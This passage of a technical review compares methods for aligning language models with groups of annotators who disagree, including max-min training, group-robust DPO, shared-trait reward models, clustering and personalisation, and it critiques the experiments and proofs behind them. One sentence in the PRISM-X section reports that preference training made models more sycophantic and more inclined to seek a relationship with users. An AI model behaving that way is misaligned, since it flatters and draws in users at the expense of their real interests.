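| Second | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
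| Third | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first policy has the highest average when groups are weighted by size. The second has the highest average when groups are weighted equally, and also the highest geometric mean. Max-min selects the third, which gives the minority only 0.1 more than the second policy does and the majority 0.2 less.

Equal weights and the geometric mean both favour the second policy, but for different reasons. Equal weights raise the minority's influence by a fixed amount, even if the minority is already the better-off group. With a power below 1, a group has more influence the worse off it is, because a small improvement for it counts in proportion to w × u^(p−1). If two groups are the same size and one has half the reward of the other, improvements for the worse-off group count twice as much at p = 0, four times as much at p = −1 and 64 times as much at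 p = −5, while under max-min only the worst-off group counts.

Shirali and colleagues defend using the average, and so does *The Sign Estimator* (2025). The latter applies a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, under which a society that chooses consistently under risk and treats everyone alike must maximise the sum of utilities.

Taken literally, max-min also ignores improvements for everyone except the worst-off. If one policy gives two groups rewards of 0.5 each and another gives them 0.9 and 0.5, max-min ranks the policies equally, although the second is better for one group and worse for neither. The usual fix, which *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes, is to break ties by the next-lowest reward, then the one after that. Power means with a finite p don't need this fix if all rewards are positive.

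### Comparing rewards between groups

*Balancing Act* (2024) defines power means only for strictly positive scores, and *Projection Optimization* (2025), which uses them to combine rewards from several groups or objectives, assumes that every reward lies between 0 and a known upper limit. Requiring positive rewards is more restrictive than it seems because Bradley–Terry reward models have no natural zero. As in Shirali and colleagues' argument for the average, an arbitrary constant can therefore determine which response max-min favours.

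For example, suppose response a is worth 2 to the first group and 0 to the second, while response b is worth 1 to both. Max-min then favours b. Adding 3 to both of the second group's rewards makes max-min favour a, although the comparisons still show only that the first group prefers a by one point and the second prefers b by one point.

Adding a constant to one group's rewards can't change which policy has the highest average reward across groups, but multiplying them by a positive constant can. With the Nash product, multiplying one group's rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking, because it scales every policy's product by the same factor, but adding a constant can. Either change can affect which policy max-min selects.

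Measuring each group's rewards from a reference point, such as the reference policy, removes the constant, but the result then depends on the reference point. If the reference policy produces a and b equally often, and the trained policy produces a with probability q, the first group gains q − 0.5 and the second gains 0.5 − q. The smaller gain is maximized at q = 0.5, an even split. But if the reference policy produces a 90% of the time, the same calculation gives q = 0.9, so a group that did badly under the reference policy still does badly after training.

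Measuring each group's shortfall from its own best policy avoids this. The first group falls short by 1 − q and the second by q, so the even split minimises the larger shortfall whatever the reference policy does. (The alignment gap is this kind of measure, with the KL penalty included.)

Neither reference point puts the groups' rewards on the same scale. To do that, a developer could stretch each group's rewards so that its worst response scores 0 and its best scores 1. A group that values two responses at 0.50 and 0.55 would then count as much as one that values them at 0 and 1. Stretching also magnifies noise. If a group answers at random, its fitted rewards still differ slightly by chance, and stretching enlarges those differences to the full scale. Normalisation can make the result independent of arbitrary constants, but the developer still has to decide how strong one group's preferences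 are relative to another's.

### The max-min training loop

Chakraborty and colleagues first fit a reward model for each group, then repeat three steps:

1. Estimate each group's average reward under the current policy.
2. Find the group with the lowest average.
3. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, minus the KL penalty.

The updates use proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. If the brevity group in the film-review experiment is worst off, the policy learns to write shorter reviews until the group that wants positive ones falls behind, and training then targets that group. The method compares the reward models' scores directly, so the constant in each model can affect which group counts as worst off.

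The loop in effect searches for weights on the groups' rewards. If the policy can be any probability distribution over responses, the max-min policy is also the best policy for some weighted average of those rewards, so a developer who already knew the weights could get the same policy from ordinary training on that average.

In the larger experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues trained Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, for three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 played the annotators and also judged the results. The figures below show how often it preferred the trained policy's answer to the original model's:

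| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% and 60.0% | 54.5% and 56.0% | 57.8% and 55.6% |
| Pooled, groups at 1:1 | 56.0% and 52.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 55.9% and 52.6% |
| Pooled, groups at 10:1 | 55.1% and 45.1% | 54.0% and 46.0% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

The max-min reward models learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the pooled model trained on balanced data is a fairer comparison than the one trained at 10:1. Against the balanced model, max-min's advantage in the first pair is 8 percentage points for the minority and 1.5 for the other group. The minority's advantage is 15 points against the 10:1 model, but that comparison changes the data as well as the objective. In the remaining pairs, the advantage over the balanced model is between 0.8 and 2.9 points.

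With only 50 test prompts and one verdict per prompt, chance would typically move a win rate by about 7 points, so none of the individual differences from balanced pooling is convincing. But max-min came out ahead in all six comparisons, which is weak evidence of a real improvement.

The majority also did slightly better under max-min than under pooled training, which is surprising for the first pair, where one group wanted answers for a child and the other wanted answers for a specialist. GPT-4 may have rewarded general quality as well as reading level. If so, the win rates are weak evidence of how the policy resolved the conflict, or of how much a majority loses under max-min when the groups' interests really are opposed.

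In principle, max-min training can make the majority much worse off for a very small gain to the minority. Suppose one policy gives 95% of people a reward of 0.90 and the other 5% a reward of 0.30, while another gives everyone 0.31. Max-min ranks the second policy higher, although each member of the majority loses 0.59 and each member of the minority gains only 0.01. The total loss is about 1,100 times the total gain.

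Defenders of giving priority to the worst-off don't have to accept this. With weights based on group size, the first policy beats the second by 0.85 to 0.31 under the geometric mean, and still wins by 0.54 to 0.31 with a power of −5. *Projection Optimization* also covers counting a group as satisfied once its combined reward passes a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, both policies are acceptable and the developer can choose the one with the higher average. These remedies make the majority's loss explicit, but the developer has to pick the power or the threshold.

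### Group-robust preference optimisation

Max-min training needs a reward model for every group. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* by adapting DPO, which trains the language model directly on comparisons. They calculate the DPO loss separately for each group and minimise the largest.

Each group has a weight, and the weights add up to one. At every step, the algorithm

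1. draws a comparison at random from the whole dataset and calculates its loss;
2. multiplies the weight of that comparison's group by exp(step size × loss × N/Nᵍ), where N is the total number of comparisons and Nᵍ is the number from that group;
3. rescales the weights so that they add up to one;
4. updates the language model on the comparison, in proportion to the group's new weight and to N/Nᵍ.

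The factor N/Nᵍ cancels the effect of group size, leaving the effect of the loss. A group with a fifth of the data comes up a fifth of the time, but each of its comparisons counts five times as much. Suppose two equal-sized groups start with equal weights and have average losses of 0.4 and 0.9. N/Nᵍ is 2 for both. With a step size of 0.25, one typical update for each group changes the weights to about 0.44 and 0.56. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the weights would reach 0.08 and 0.92.

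Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst group's loss approaches its lowest possible value if the loss is convex, as it is when developers train only the model's final layer. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of training steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps.

The method also adds a description of the group to each prompt, so the trained model can answer the same question differently for each group instead of finding one compromise. Ramesh and colleagues prove that if the policy can take any form, the best policy under the worst-group objective is the same as under the ordinary one, because each group gets its own best policy. The group weights matter in practice because the groups share a model's parameters and a limited amount of training. The method can therefore help with a group that is hard to fit, but it doesn't determine how to respond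 when the user's group is unknown.

Ramesh and colleagues first tested their method on two simulated groups with different reward functions, using 300 comparisons. It had a lower worst-group loss in all three scenarios than ordinary training or fixed weights that correct only for group size. When the groups differed only in size, it was only slightly better than the fixed weights. When the groups were the same size but one's preferences were harder to learn, their adaptive weights still helped, while the fixed weights made no difference.

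The test on real opinions used Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It replaced the DPO loss with a squared error, which makes the policy less likely to treat every recorded choice as certain. Over five runs, the method improved accuracy for the worst-fitted country and narrowed the gap in loss between the best- and worst-fitted countries.

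The second and fifth groups started out worst. If Ramesh and colleagues numbered the countries in the order they list them, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan supplied the most data. So protecting the worst-fitted group does not necessarily protect a minority. The experiment also reduced each country to a single view, because the "preferred" response was always the country's most popular answer. Someone who disagreed with most of their compatriots could influence the training data only by changing which answer was most popular.

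### A group that answers at random

A group's loss can be high even when the model hasn't neglected that group. If one group's annotators choose at random, no model can do better than predict 50% for each choice, which gives an average log loss of 0.693. If every other group's loss falls to 0.4, the random group still has the highest loss, so its weight keeps growing and training on the other groups nearly stops.

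The result is worse if the model isn't given the annotator's group. Suppose everyone outside the random group prefers response A 80% of the time. Any prediction above 50% for A raises the random group's loss above 0.693, so the worst group's loss is lowest when the model predicts 50%. With that prediction, the policy learns nothing from the preference for A that everyone else shares.

Max-min training on rewards can fail in a similar way. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) states a lemma that the worst-off group is always the one whose own best policy has the highest entropy. This would often be the group with the weakest preferences, since its best policy stays close to the reference policy.

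However, the lemma doesn't hold for all rewards. If one group values two responses at 1 and 0, and another values both at 10, the first group is always worse off. But with a uniform reference policy, the second group, which is indifferent, has the best policy with higher entropy. This is possible because adding a constant to a group's rewards can change whether it is worst off without changing its best policy. The lemma does describe a real danger when a developer measures gains over the reference policy, because an indifferent group never gains anything and so tends to look worst off.

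One remedy is to subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss that any model could achieve for it, which is 0.693 for the group that chooses at random and 0.50 for the group that prefers A 80% of the time. Minimising the larger of the two excess losses gives a prediction of about 66% for A, compared with 50% when minimising the larger raw loss. A model that receives the group as an input can reduce both excess losses to zero. But the developer has to estimate the lowest achievable loss, which is difficult for a group with little data.

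Another reply is to limit how much of the training signal the worst group can take. Ramesh and colleagues propose a mixed objective:

loss = (1 − χ) × weighted average of the groups' losses + χ × worst group's loss

Suppose the majority has a loss of 0.4 and a weight of 0.8, while the minority has a loss of 0.9 and a weight of 0.2. The weighted average is 0.50. With χ = 0.5, the mixed loss is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70.

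As long as the minority has the higher loss, the mixed objective is equivalent to giving the majority a weight of 0.4 and the minority 0.6. Reducing the minority's loss by 0.1 is then worthwhile only if it raises the majority's by less than 0.15. Even if a group that answered at random always had the highest loss, the other groups would keep half of their original weight. The mixed objective therefore addresses the objections about harm to the majority and about random answers. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ to future work and acknowledge that their method offers no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult to fit.

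### Why separate reward models fail small groups

Giving a group more weight doesn't give the developer more information about what its members want. If each group has its own reward model, the error in the estimated reward is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of judgements from that group. The estimate for a group that supplies 5% of the data therefore has about 4.5 times the error of an estimate that uses all the data. Training can then optimise a policy heavily for a reward that misrepresents the group it is meant to help.

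Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that max-min training served the minority worse as its share fell. The training came close to parity only when the minority's share reached about 20%, the share used in Chakraborty and colleagues' original experiment.

Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, rests on the observation that groups with different priorities often value some of the same things. The reward for each group is a mixture of shared traits:

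reward for group g = features of the response × shared trait matrix × mixing weights of group g

The trait matrix turns a long list of features into a few traits, such as correctness or brevity. The model learns this matrix from everyone's judgements and learns only the mixing weights separately for each group. With 1,000 features and 16 traits, for example, a small group's judgements have to determine 16 weights instead of 1,000.

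Mukherjee and colleagues go further and state that the error for every group shrinks as the entire dataset grows. This can't hold in general, because one comparison from a group among a million reveals almost nothing about that group's mixing weights, however accurately the model estimates the traits. The published proof starts from an average over groups, in which each group's error is paired only with that group's data, but then applies the bound to each group as if its error were paired with everyone's data. The argument for sharing doesn't depend on this claim, because sharing still leaves fewer numbers to estimate from the same data.

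The main test used school mathematics problems. The simulated majority wanted short, correct solutions, and the minority wanted correct solutions with detailed reasoning through questions and answers. The win rates below show how often the minority's scoring rule favoured each method's solution over one from a max-min policy trained on the true rewards:

| Minority's share of the data | Separate reward models | Shared traits |
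|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The gain of up to 20% in win rate reported in the abstract is the 20-point difference at a minority share of 5%. Separate reward models did better when the minority share was 15% or more. This pattern makes sense if sharing across groups helps when data are scarce but keeps the model from learning everything particular to a group when data are plentiful. Even the policy with the best result lost to the policy with the true rewards more than two thirds of the time.

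The scarcity of minority data can't explain all the figures, though. Separate reward models did far worse at 5% than at 1%, despite having five times as much minority data, and the shared-trait model did best when the minority was smallest. Variation between training runs may therefore have contributed to the largest gain. On film reviews, the shared-trait model was ahead at every minority share, by between 0.8 and 7.5 points. Both groups in that experiment liked brevity, so the model had a common trait to learn. A minority with nothing in common with the majority would benefit much less.

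### Keeping the conflicting policies

All of these objectives produce a single trained model. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) instead look for a set of policies that contains the best one for each group. A policy is Pareto-optimal, in the usual sense, if no other policy satisfies all the preferences it satisfies and at least one more. Two policies that favor opposite sides of a dispute can both be Pareto-optimal, and the method is meant to keep both.

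It treats each recorded comparison as a separate objective and uses lexicase selection. The algorithm starts with a pool of random candidate policies or reward functions and puts the comparisons in random order. It keeps only the candidates that rank the first pair correctly, then only those that also rank the second pair correctly, and so on. If no remaining candidate ranks a pair correctly, the algorithm skips that pair. The process ends when one candidate is left or the comparisons run out. The algorithm repeats this process with new random orders to fill a new pool, makes small random changes to the candidates in it, and starts again.

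When two judgements contradict each other, the one that comes first in the random order prevails. If a minority supplies 20% of the judgements on a disputed pair, a minority judgement comes first about 20% of the time, so some of the selected candidates should agree with the minority. A developer can then match users to policies in the set with a few example choices, or look for a response that none of the policies rates badly. Unlike a distributional reward model, each policy can represent one group's views consistently across many prompts.

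Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that each group's best policy is Pareto-optimal if the preferences contain no noise. That condition is demanding, because a careless judgement is an objective like any other and will sometimes come first. The result can also fail when judgements are missing. Suppose the first group prefers a to b and d to c, but the data include only its judgement on a and b, along with the second group's preference for c over d. A policy that satisfies both recorded judgements beats the first group's best policy on the data, although the first group would like it less. The theorem therefore requires each group's judgements to cover the pairs on which groups disagree.

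### Choosing whose feedback to collect

Before training, a developer can also help a badly represented group by collecting more of its judgements. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who uses a language model to guess most people's preferences and can afford human judgements for only some of the comparisons. The guesses are better for some people than for others, so the developer has to decide which people's guessed preferences to replace with human judgements.

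Ding and colleagues score how well the training data represent each person as 1 minus the mean squared error of their labels. A human judgement counts as having no error. This score has a fixed zero and the same range for everyone, which avoids the unknown constants in rewards. They combine people's scores with a power-type objective like the one above and estimate the value of asking for a judgement as roughly

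expected reduction in error × person's weight × (person's score + 0.5)^(p−1)

Ding and colleagues chose the constant 0.5. Their algorithm uses three larger language models to estimate the errors and repeatedly selects the comparison with the highest value. They prove that this maximises the estimated objective for a given budget, and that a sufficiently negative p leads to the max-min allocation if that allocation is unique. Fixed weights can also guarantee a minimum. If some allocation can meet a minimum standard for every group, they show that suitable fixed weights make such an allocation optimal even at p = 1.

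Random answers are a problem here too. When the language model's probabilities are accurate, its expected error is greatest for choices that are close to a coin toss, so the method may use much of its budget on people who answer inconsistently. Their scores rise because each human judgement counts as error-free, even if it doesn't help predict their next choice.

In the main experiments, the developer could buy judgements for 20% of the comparisons. The people were synthetic personas, and the "human" judgements were labels already in the dataset. Ding and colleagues picked a random 10% of the personas as a target group. Doubling the target group's weight at p = 1 raised its average score by 9 to 10 percentage points, but it took more than a third of the budget and lowered the average for everyone and for the worst-represented tenth. Also lowering p to −5 reduced the target group's gain to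 about 4 points and the loss in the overall average to between 0.11 and 0.20 points.

Lowering p to −5 without favouring the target group raised the average for the worst-represented tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 points. This is partly because even a power that looks extreme can have little effect when everyone's scores are close together. In one collection of personas, that tenth started with an average score of 0.77, compared with 0.82 overall, so even at p = −5 the formula gives a badly represented persona only about 25% more weight than an average one. Membership of the target group, by comparison, doubles a persona's weight.

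Ding and colleagues then trained policies on the resulting data. With the target group's weight doubled and p at −5, the policies achieved 75–86% of the improvement in average predictive accuracy that a full set of true labels would have brought, compared with 50–59% for the best competing method. But in the two collections where the researchers compared four settings of the weights and p, each measure of accuracy for personas seen in training varied by at most 0.13 points. Choosing informative comparisons instead of random ones made a difference of at least 0.37 points. The method's advantage after training thus came mostly from finding errors in the language model's guesses, and the developer's decision about whom to favour had almost no effect.

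Thirteen people also ranked answers from four policies for a selection of 96 personas and prompts. The method's average rank was 2.30, where 1 is best, compared with 2.75 for random selection and 2.31 for training on all the true labels. The raters judged how well an answer suited the persona's description rather than their own preferences.

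## Protecting groups that are not labelled

Max-min training and group-robust preference optimisation both require the developer to know which annotators belong to which group. Most preference datasets don't record this, so the developer has to infer the groups from the judgements. That usually requires a record of which judgements came from the same person. The PRISM dataset has this record because it gives every participant a stable ID, but a dataset of anonymous triples doesn't.

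### Clustering annotators by their choices

Chakraborty and colleagues infer groups by expectation-maximisation, a general method for fitting a model when the data lack some variable, in this case group membership. The developer chooses the number of groups, starts with one reward model for each, and alternates between two steps:

1. For each annotator, calculate how probable all of their choices are under each reward model, and assign the annotator to the model that makes those choices most probable.
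2. Refit each reward model to the judgements of its assigned annotators.

Suppose one reward model gives an annotator's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The products are 0.34 and 0.09, so the annotator joins the first model's group. The steps repeat until no annotator changes group.

In Chakraborty and colleagues' test, this method put all 60 simulated annotators in the right group by the fourth round. The test was easy because the algorithm started with the correct number of groups, two, and each had 30 members. The groups, both simulated by GPT-4, also had opposite preferences by design, so a few choices were enough to reveal an annotator's group.

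Real groups overlap much more. Suppose two groups favour opposite responses on every pair, and the reward models describe both groups correctly. If members choose their group's favourite 90% of the time, five choices per annotator are enough to assign 99% of annotators to the right group. If they choose it 60% of the time, which is still a larger difference than between most demographic groups, five choices are enough for only 68%. Reaching 95% takes about 65 choices per annotator.

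Clustering errors do more damage when one group is small. If the minority makes up 10% of annotators and the algorithm places 68% of each group correctly, about four fifths of the people in the "minority" cluster belong to the majority. A max-min objective would then protect a cluster made up mostly of majority annotators.

### Why one comparison per person is not enough

If each person gives only one comparison, even unlimited data can fail to reveal a minority. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, using a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half. Every comparison then splits 50–50, no matter what the two halves disagree about or how strongly.

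The same problem can hide a smaller group. Suppose the rewards for a long, a medium and a short response are 3, 0 and −3 for people who like length, and the reverse for people who like brevity. In one population, 80% like length and 20% like brevity. In another, 60% like length and 40% don't care. Both populations prefer long to medium and medium to short by 77 to 23, and long to short by 80 to 20. A developer who has only these votes can't tell whether there is a minority that wants short responses.

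Asking each person to pick the best of all three separates the two populations:

| Population | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% like length, 20% like brevity | 76% | 5% | 19% |
| 60% like length, 40% don't care | 70% | 16% | 13% |

People with strong preferences in either direction rarely pick the medium response, while people who don't care pick it a third of the time. Drawing on a 2012 result from econometrics, Chidambaram and colleagues show that one choice from three responses per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, under these conditions:

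- Each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, and people differ only in their weights.
- People choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, extended to three or more responses.
- The features of the responses vary freely in every direction around zero.
- The responses that people see don't depend on their preferences.
- Very large weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages, such as its mean and variance, to determine its shape.

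The proof also assumes an unlimited number of people, so it doesn't establish how many a developer would need. The fourth condition fails in datasets like PRISM, where participants write their own prompts. Someone with strong religious views may ask about religion more often, so their preferences influence which responses they see.

The "necessity" of choices among three options in the paper's subtitle applies only when each person supplies very little data. Chidambaram and colleagues also show that varied two-way comparisons can reveal one person's weights if that person makes at least as many comparisons as there are features, but a realistic reward model has far too many features for that. Finding a few distinct groups takes less data than measuring every individual, because people in the same group can share a reward model.

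In a test with simulated annotators, Chidambaram and colleagues created three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and gave each annotator a single choice. Their algorithm resembles Chakraborty and colleagues' but trains policies directly, and can divide an annotator's weight between groups. The table shows how accurately the resulting policies predicted each personality's choices:

| Training | First personality (30%) | Its opposite (30%) | Third personality (40%) |
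|---|---|---|---|
| True groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| Clustering, best of three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Clustering, better of two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One pooled policy | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Choices among three responses helped the opposed personalities but lowered accuracy for the largest group, and clustering still performed much worse than knowing the groups. Some of the improvement may come from the extra information in each answer, since picking one response over two others implies two comparisons.

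With 32 answers per annotator, simulated from opinion polls in four countries, clustering raised accuracy for Britain, the smallest group, from 68.1% to 71.0%, but lowered it for Indonesia, the second smallest, from 73.2% to 71.5%. Chidambaram and colleagues then combined the policies into one that limits the largest shortfall of any group. Its worst shortfall was 1.73, compared with 3.18 under pooled training. But they measured each shortfall against the policy the algorithm had learned for an inferred group, so the measure can miss a minority's loss if a cluster mixes that minority with other people.

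### Telling a minority from careless annotators

Besides lasting disagreement and mistakes, an 80–20 vote may come from people who have no preference but must pick something. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous two-way choices can't distinguish these causes, and that asking some annotators the same question twice can help. Three populations that all vote 80–20 illustrate how:

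| Population | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% always choose A, 20% always choose B | 32% | 0% |
| Everyone chooses A 80% of the time | 32% | 32% |
| 60% always choose A, 40% guess | 32% | 20% |

The difference between the two columns measures lasting disagreement. It is 32 points in the first population, zero in the second and 12 in the third. A mixture of careless people and real dissenters could also produce a 12-point difference, so Saravanan and colleagues recommend letting some annotators abstain as well. In the third population, 40% would presumably abstain.

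The calculation assumes that the two answers are independent once a person's preferences are fixed. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which would make a guess look like a lasting preference. The method also needs many judgements. Saravanan and colleagues used 512 ordinary judgements for each question in their synthetic tests, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with the option to abstain. MultiPref has only four annotators per pair, so a developer using it would have to combine evidence across similar questions.

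Some older methods treat dissent as error. The algorithm in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) also uses expectation-maximisation, but it assumes each pair has one true preference and estimates how often each annotator reverses it. Someone who consistently held a minority view would therefore look like a very poor annotator.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) uses agreement between annotators to try to separate the two. All annotators judge the same pairs, and the spectral meta-learner calculates a weight for each person from how their answers vary with everyone else's. If people make mistakes independently, someone who matches the majority view 80% of the time gets a clearly positive weight, someone who answers at random gets a weight near zero, and someone who reverses the majority view 80% of the time gets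 a negative weight.

The test used a simulated hopping robot and 15 simulated users. Eleven users wanted the robot to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. Early in the robot's training, the weights separated the two groups. Later the robot learned to do both, the groups stopped disagreeing about its behaviour, and the separation disappeared. In a larger crowd, with 110 users in the majority and 40 in the minority, an automatic clustering step also found two groups early in training. Combining the answers within each cluster gave labels with about 1% error for the minority and none for the majority.

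These groups disagreed often enough for one number per person to distinguish them. But a minority annotator who shares the majority's view on 75% of pairs and opposes it on the rest would get about the same weight as a careless annotator who makes errors 25% of the time. Agreement within each group could still reveal the difference, because two consistent members of the minority would agree on every pair, while two careless annotators would agree on only 62.5%. A developer should therefore look at which annotators make the same unusual choices, as well as how unusual each annotator is.

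The weights can also harm a minority if a developer uses them only to produce one label per pair. A negative weight reverses a person's vote, so when a minority member chooses B, the label moves toward A. Chhan and colleagues see detecting minorities as a first step towards learning a separate reward for each group, and leave open how to balance those rewards. They acknowledge that the method needs every user to answer every question, which rarely happens in large preference datasets.

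### Inferring each user's preferences

Instead of dividing people into a fixed number of groups, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer a latent variable for each user. This is a list of numbers, z, that stands for whatever hidden context makes the user's preferences distinctive. One part of the model, the encoder, reads several of the user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over z. The reward model then scores a response using both its text and a value of z drawn from that distribution. Training minimises

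loss = −log P(user's choice, given z) + KL(encoder's distribution, prior distribution)

The first term favours values of z that help predict the user's choices. The second keeps the distribution close to a prior shared by all users, unless the comparisons give evidence for moving away from it. When a new user answers a few questions, the encoder can estimate z without any retraining of the reward model.

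Rewards for different users can be on very different scales. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each raw reward with the average probability that the user would prefer the response to others in the data. This average is a Borda count for one person, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

They tested the method on simulated users who each judged responses by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty:

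| Simulated users and base model | Bradley–Terry | Distributional preference learning | With a latent variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Two users, Llama-2-7B | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |
| Four users, GPT-2 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all users agreed, because they wanted to test conflicting preferences. When two equally common users always disagree, no reward model that ignores the user can exceed 50% accuracy, so the large gains come from an unusually favourable case. With four users, who sometimes agreed, the gain was 8 points. The method still beat the others when a quarter of the user's sample answers were wrong, and matched the Bradley–Terry model when half were wrong, which left the answers with no information.

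The reward model can also learn to ignore z, a failure called posterior collapse. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) attributes it to noisy answers, which make z unreliable, and to prompts and responses that contain enough information to predict most choices without z. The second cause is a particular risk for minorities, since a model can predict most choices without learning what distinguishes minority users. A developer can check for collapse by reversing all of a user's choices and seeing whether the encoder's estimate of z changes.

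### Tests with real users

Real people agree more often than these simulated users. According to *PEBS* (2026), a pooled reward model trained on PRISM correctly predicted 64% of the choices of 278 participants who were not in its training data. Personalisation therefore has to improve on a pooled model that already predicts new people's choices moderately well.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this with 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, two years after they had first given their preferences. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

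- an off-the-shelf Llama model
- a model with a description of the user in its prompt
- a model trained by DPO on everyone's PRISM judgements
- a model trained on the same judgements, with a learned set of numbers for each user

Participants preferred both models trained on PRISM to the other two, but training on individual data brought only marginal gains over training on pooled data. Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled training may itself achieve some personalisation, because people with different preferences tend to ask different questions. Preferences may also have changed over two years, and the original study collected only about five conversations per person.

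A small average gain doesn't rule out a large one for a few people with unusual preferences, but it does weaken the case that personalisation would greatly help most people. The result also makes earlier simulations less convincing. When GPT-4o simulated the same participants, it reproduced the overall ranking of the models but predicted individual judgements much less reliably than people's own repeated judgements did. The simulated users were also far more alike than the real ones, so methods for finding hidden groups may look better in simulation than they would in practice.

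### What personalisation leaves open

Personalisation can remove the conflict between groups when a response mainly affects the person who asked for it, but other responses affect people outside the conversation. If a landlord asks for help with a letter to a tenant, a reward model conditioned on the landlord gives no weight to what the tenant wants. Poddar and colleagues state that their method "does not aim to reconcile the diversity" of preferences. A developer still has to decide how to weigh the interests of people other than the user. The user's ratings may not reflect their own interests either. In PRISM-X, training on preferences made models more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and people rewarded both behaviours in the short term.

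Users who have provided little data are also at a disadvantage if their preferences are rare. Suppose 20% of users want short answers, the rest want long ones, and everyone picks the length they want 80% of the time. After a user picks one long answer, Bayes' rule gives a 94% probability that they prefer long answers. A user has to pick a short answer three times before the probability that they prefer short answers is equally high. This difference comes from using accurate information about the population, and ignoring that information would cause more mistakes overall. Better-chosen questions can reduce the number of answers needed. In Poddar and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, selecting the most informative comparisons halved that number.

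A user who has answered nothing gets a default. The personalised model in PRISM-X learned its default alongside the individual settings, using

loss = α × loss with the user's own numbers + (1 − α) × loss with generic numbers

The ordinary DPO loss trains the generic numbers on everyone's judgements, so the default is again a pooled model, and the questions about majority preference and average utility remain for new users. A developer could instead train the default with a fairness-weighted objective, or let new users choose between a few distinct starting points. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) makes it easier to move away from a default by learning a set of shared reward functions, so that a new user's answers only have to determine how to combine them.

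### Incentives to misreport

Like the Borda count and low-quantile scores, fairness-weighted objectives can reward annotators for misreporting their preferences. Suppose two groups want opposite responses and the developer minimises the larger of their shortfalls. If each group's rewards for the two responses differ by 1, the policy splits its output evenly. If one group makes its difference look like 2, the policy produces that group's favourite two thirds of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, members can do this by choosing their favourite 88% of the time instead of 73%, which overstates how sure they are without misstating which response they prefer.

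Clustering also gives annotators an incentive to coordinate or exaggerate their answers. In pooled training, 1% of annotators supply 1% of the judgements. If those people coordinate closely enough to form one of two clusters, a max-min objective can give them as much influence as everyone else combined. People with slightly unusual views would also gain by exaggerating their differences until the algorithm gave them their own cluster.

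Filtering out coordinated annotators could remove sincere minorities too. The 2014 paper that introduced the spectral meta-learner showed that the method's weights can expose a "cartel", a small group that tries to steer the result away from the truth. Chhan and colleagues use the same weights to find minority viewpoints, since a minority, like a cartel, consistently disagrees with the majority. Capping the weight any cluster can gain beyond its share of annotators would reduce the reward for coordination, but it would also limit the protection for a real minority.

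The clustering experiments used simulated annotators, which have no incentives, so the results don't show how common misreporting would be. If a developer trains on feedback from users or organised campaigns, these groups have more reason to misreport than paid annotators do.

Personalisation weakens the incentive to misreport preferences, because a user who does so mostly makes their own responses worse. It doesn't remove that incentive if the same answers also train the default. In the PRISM-X loss, each judgement affects the generic numbers with a weight of 1 − α, so someone who wants to change what other people see can still gain by exaggerating.
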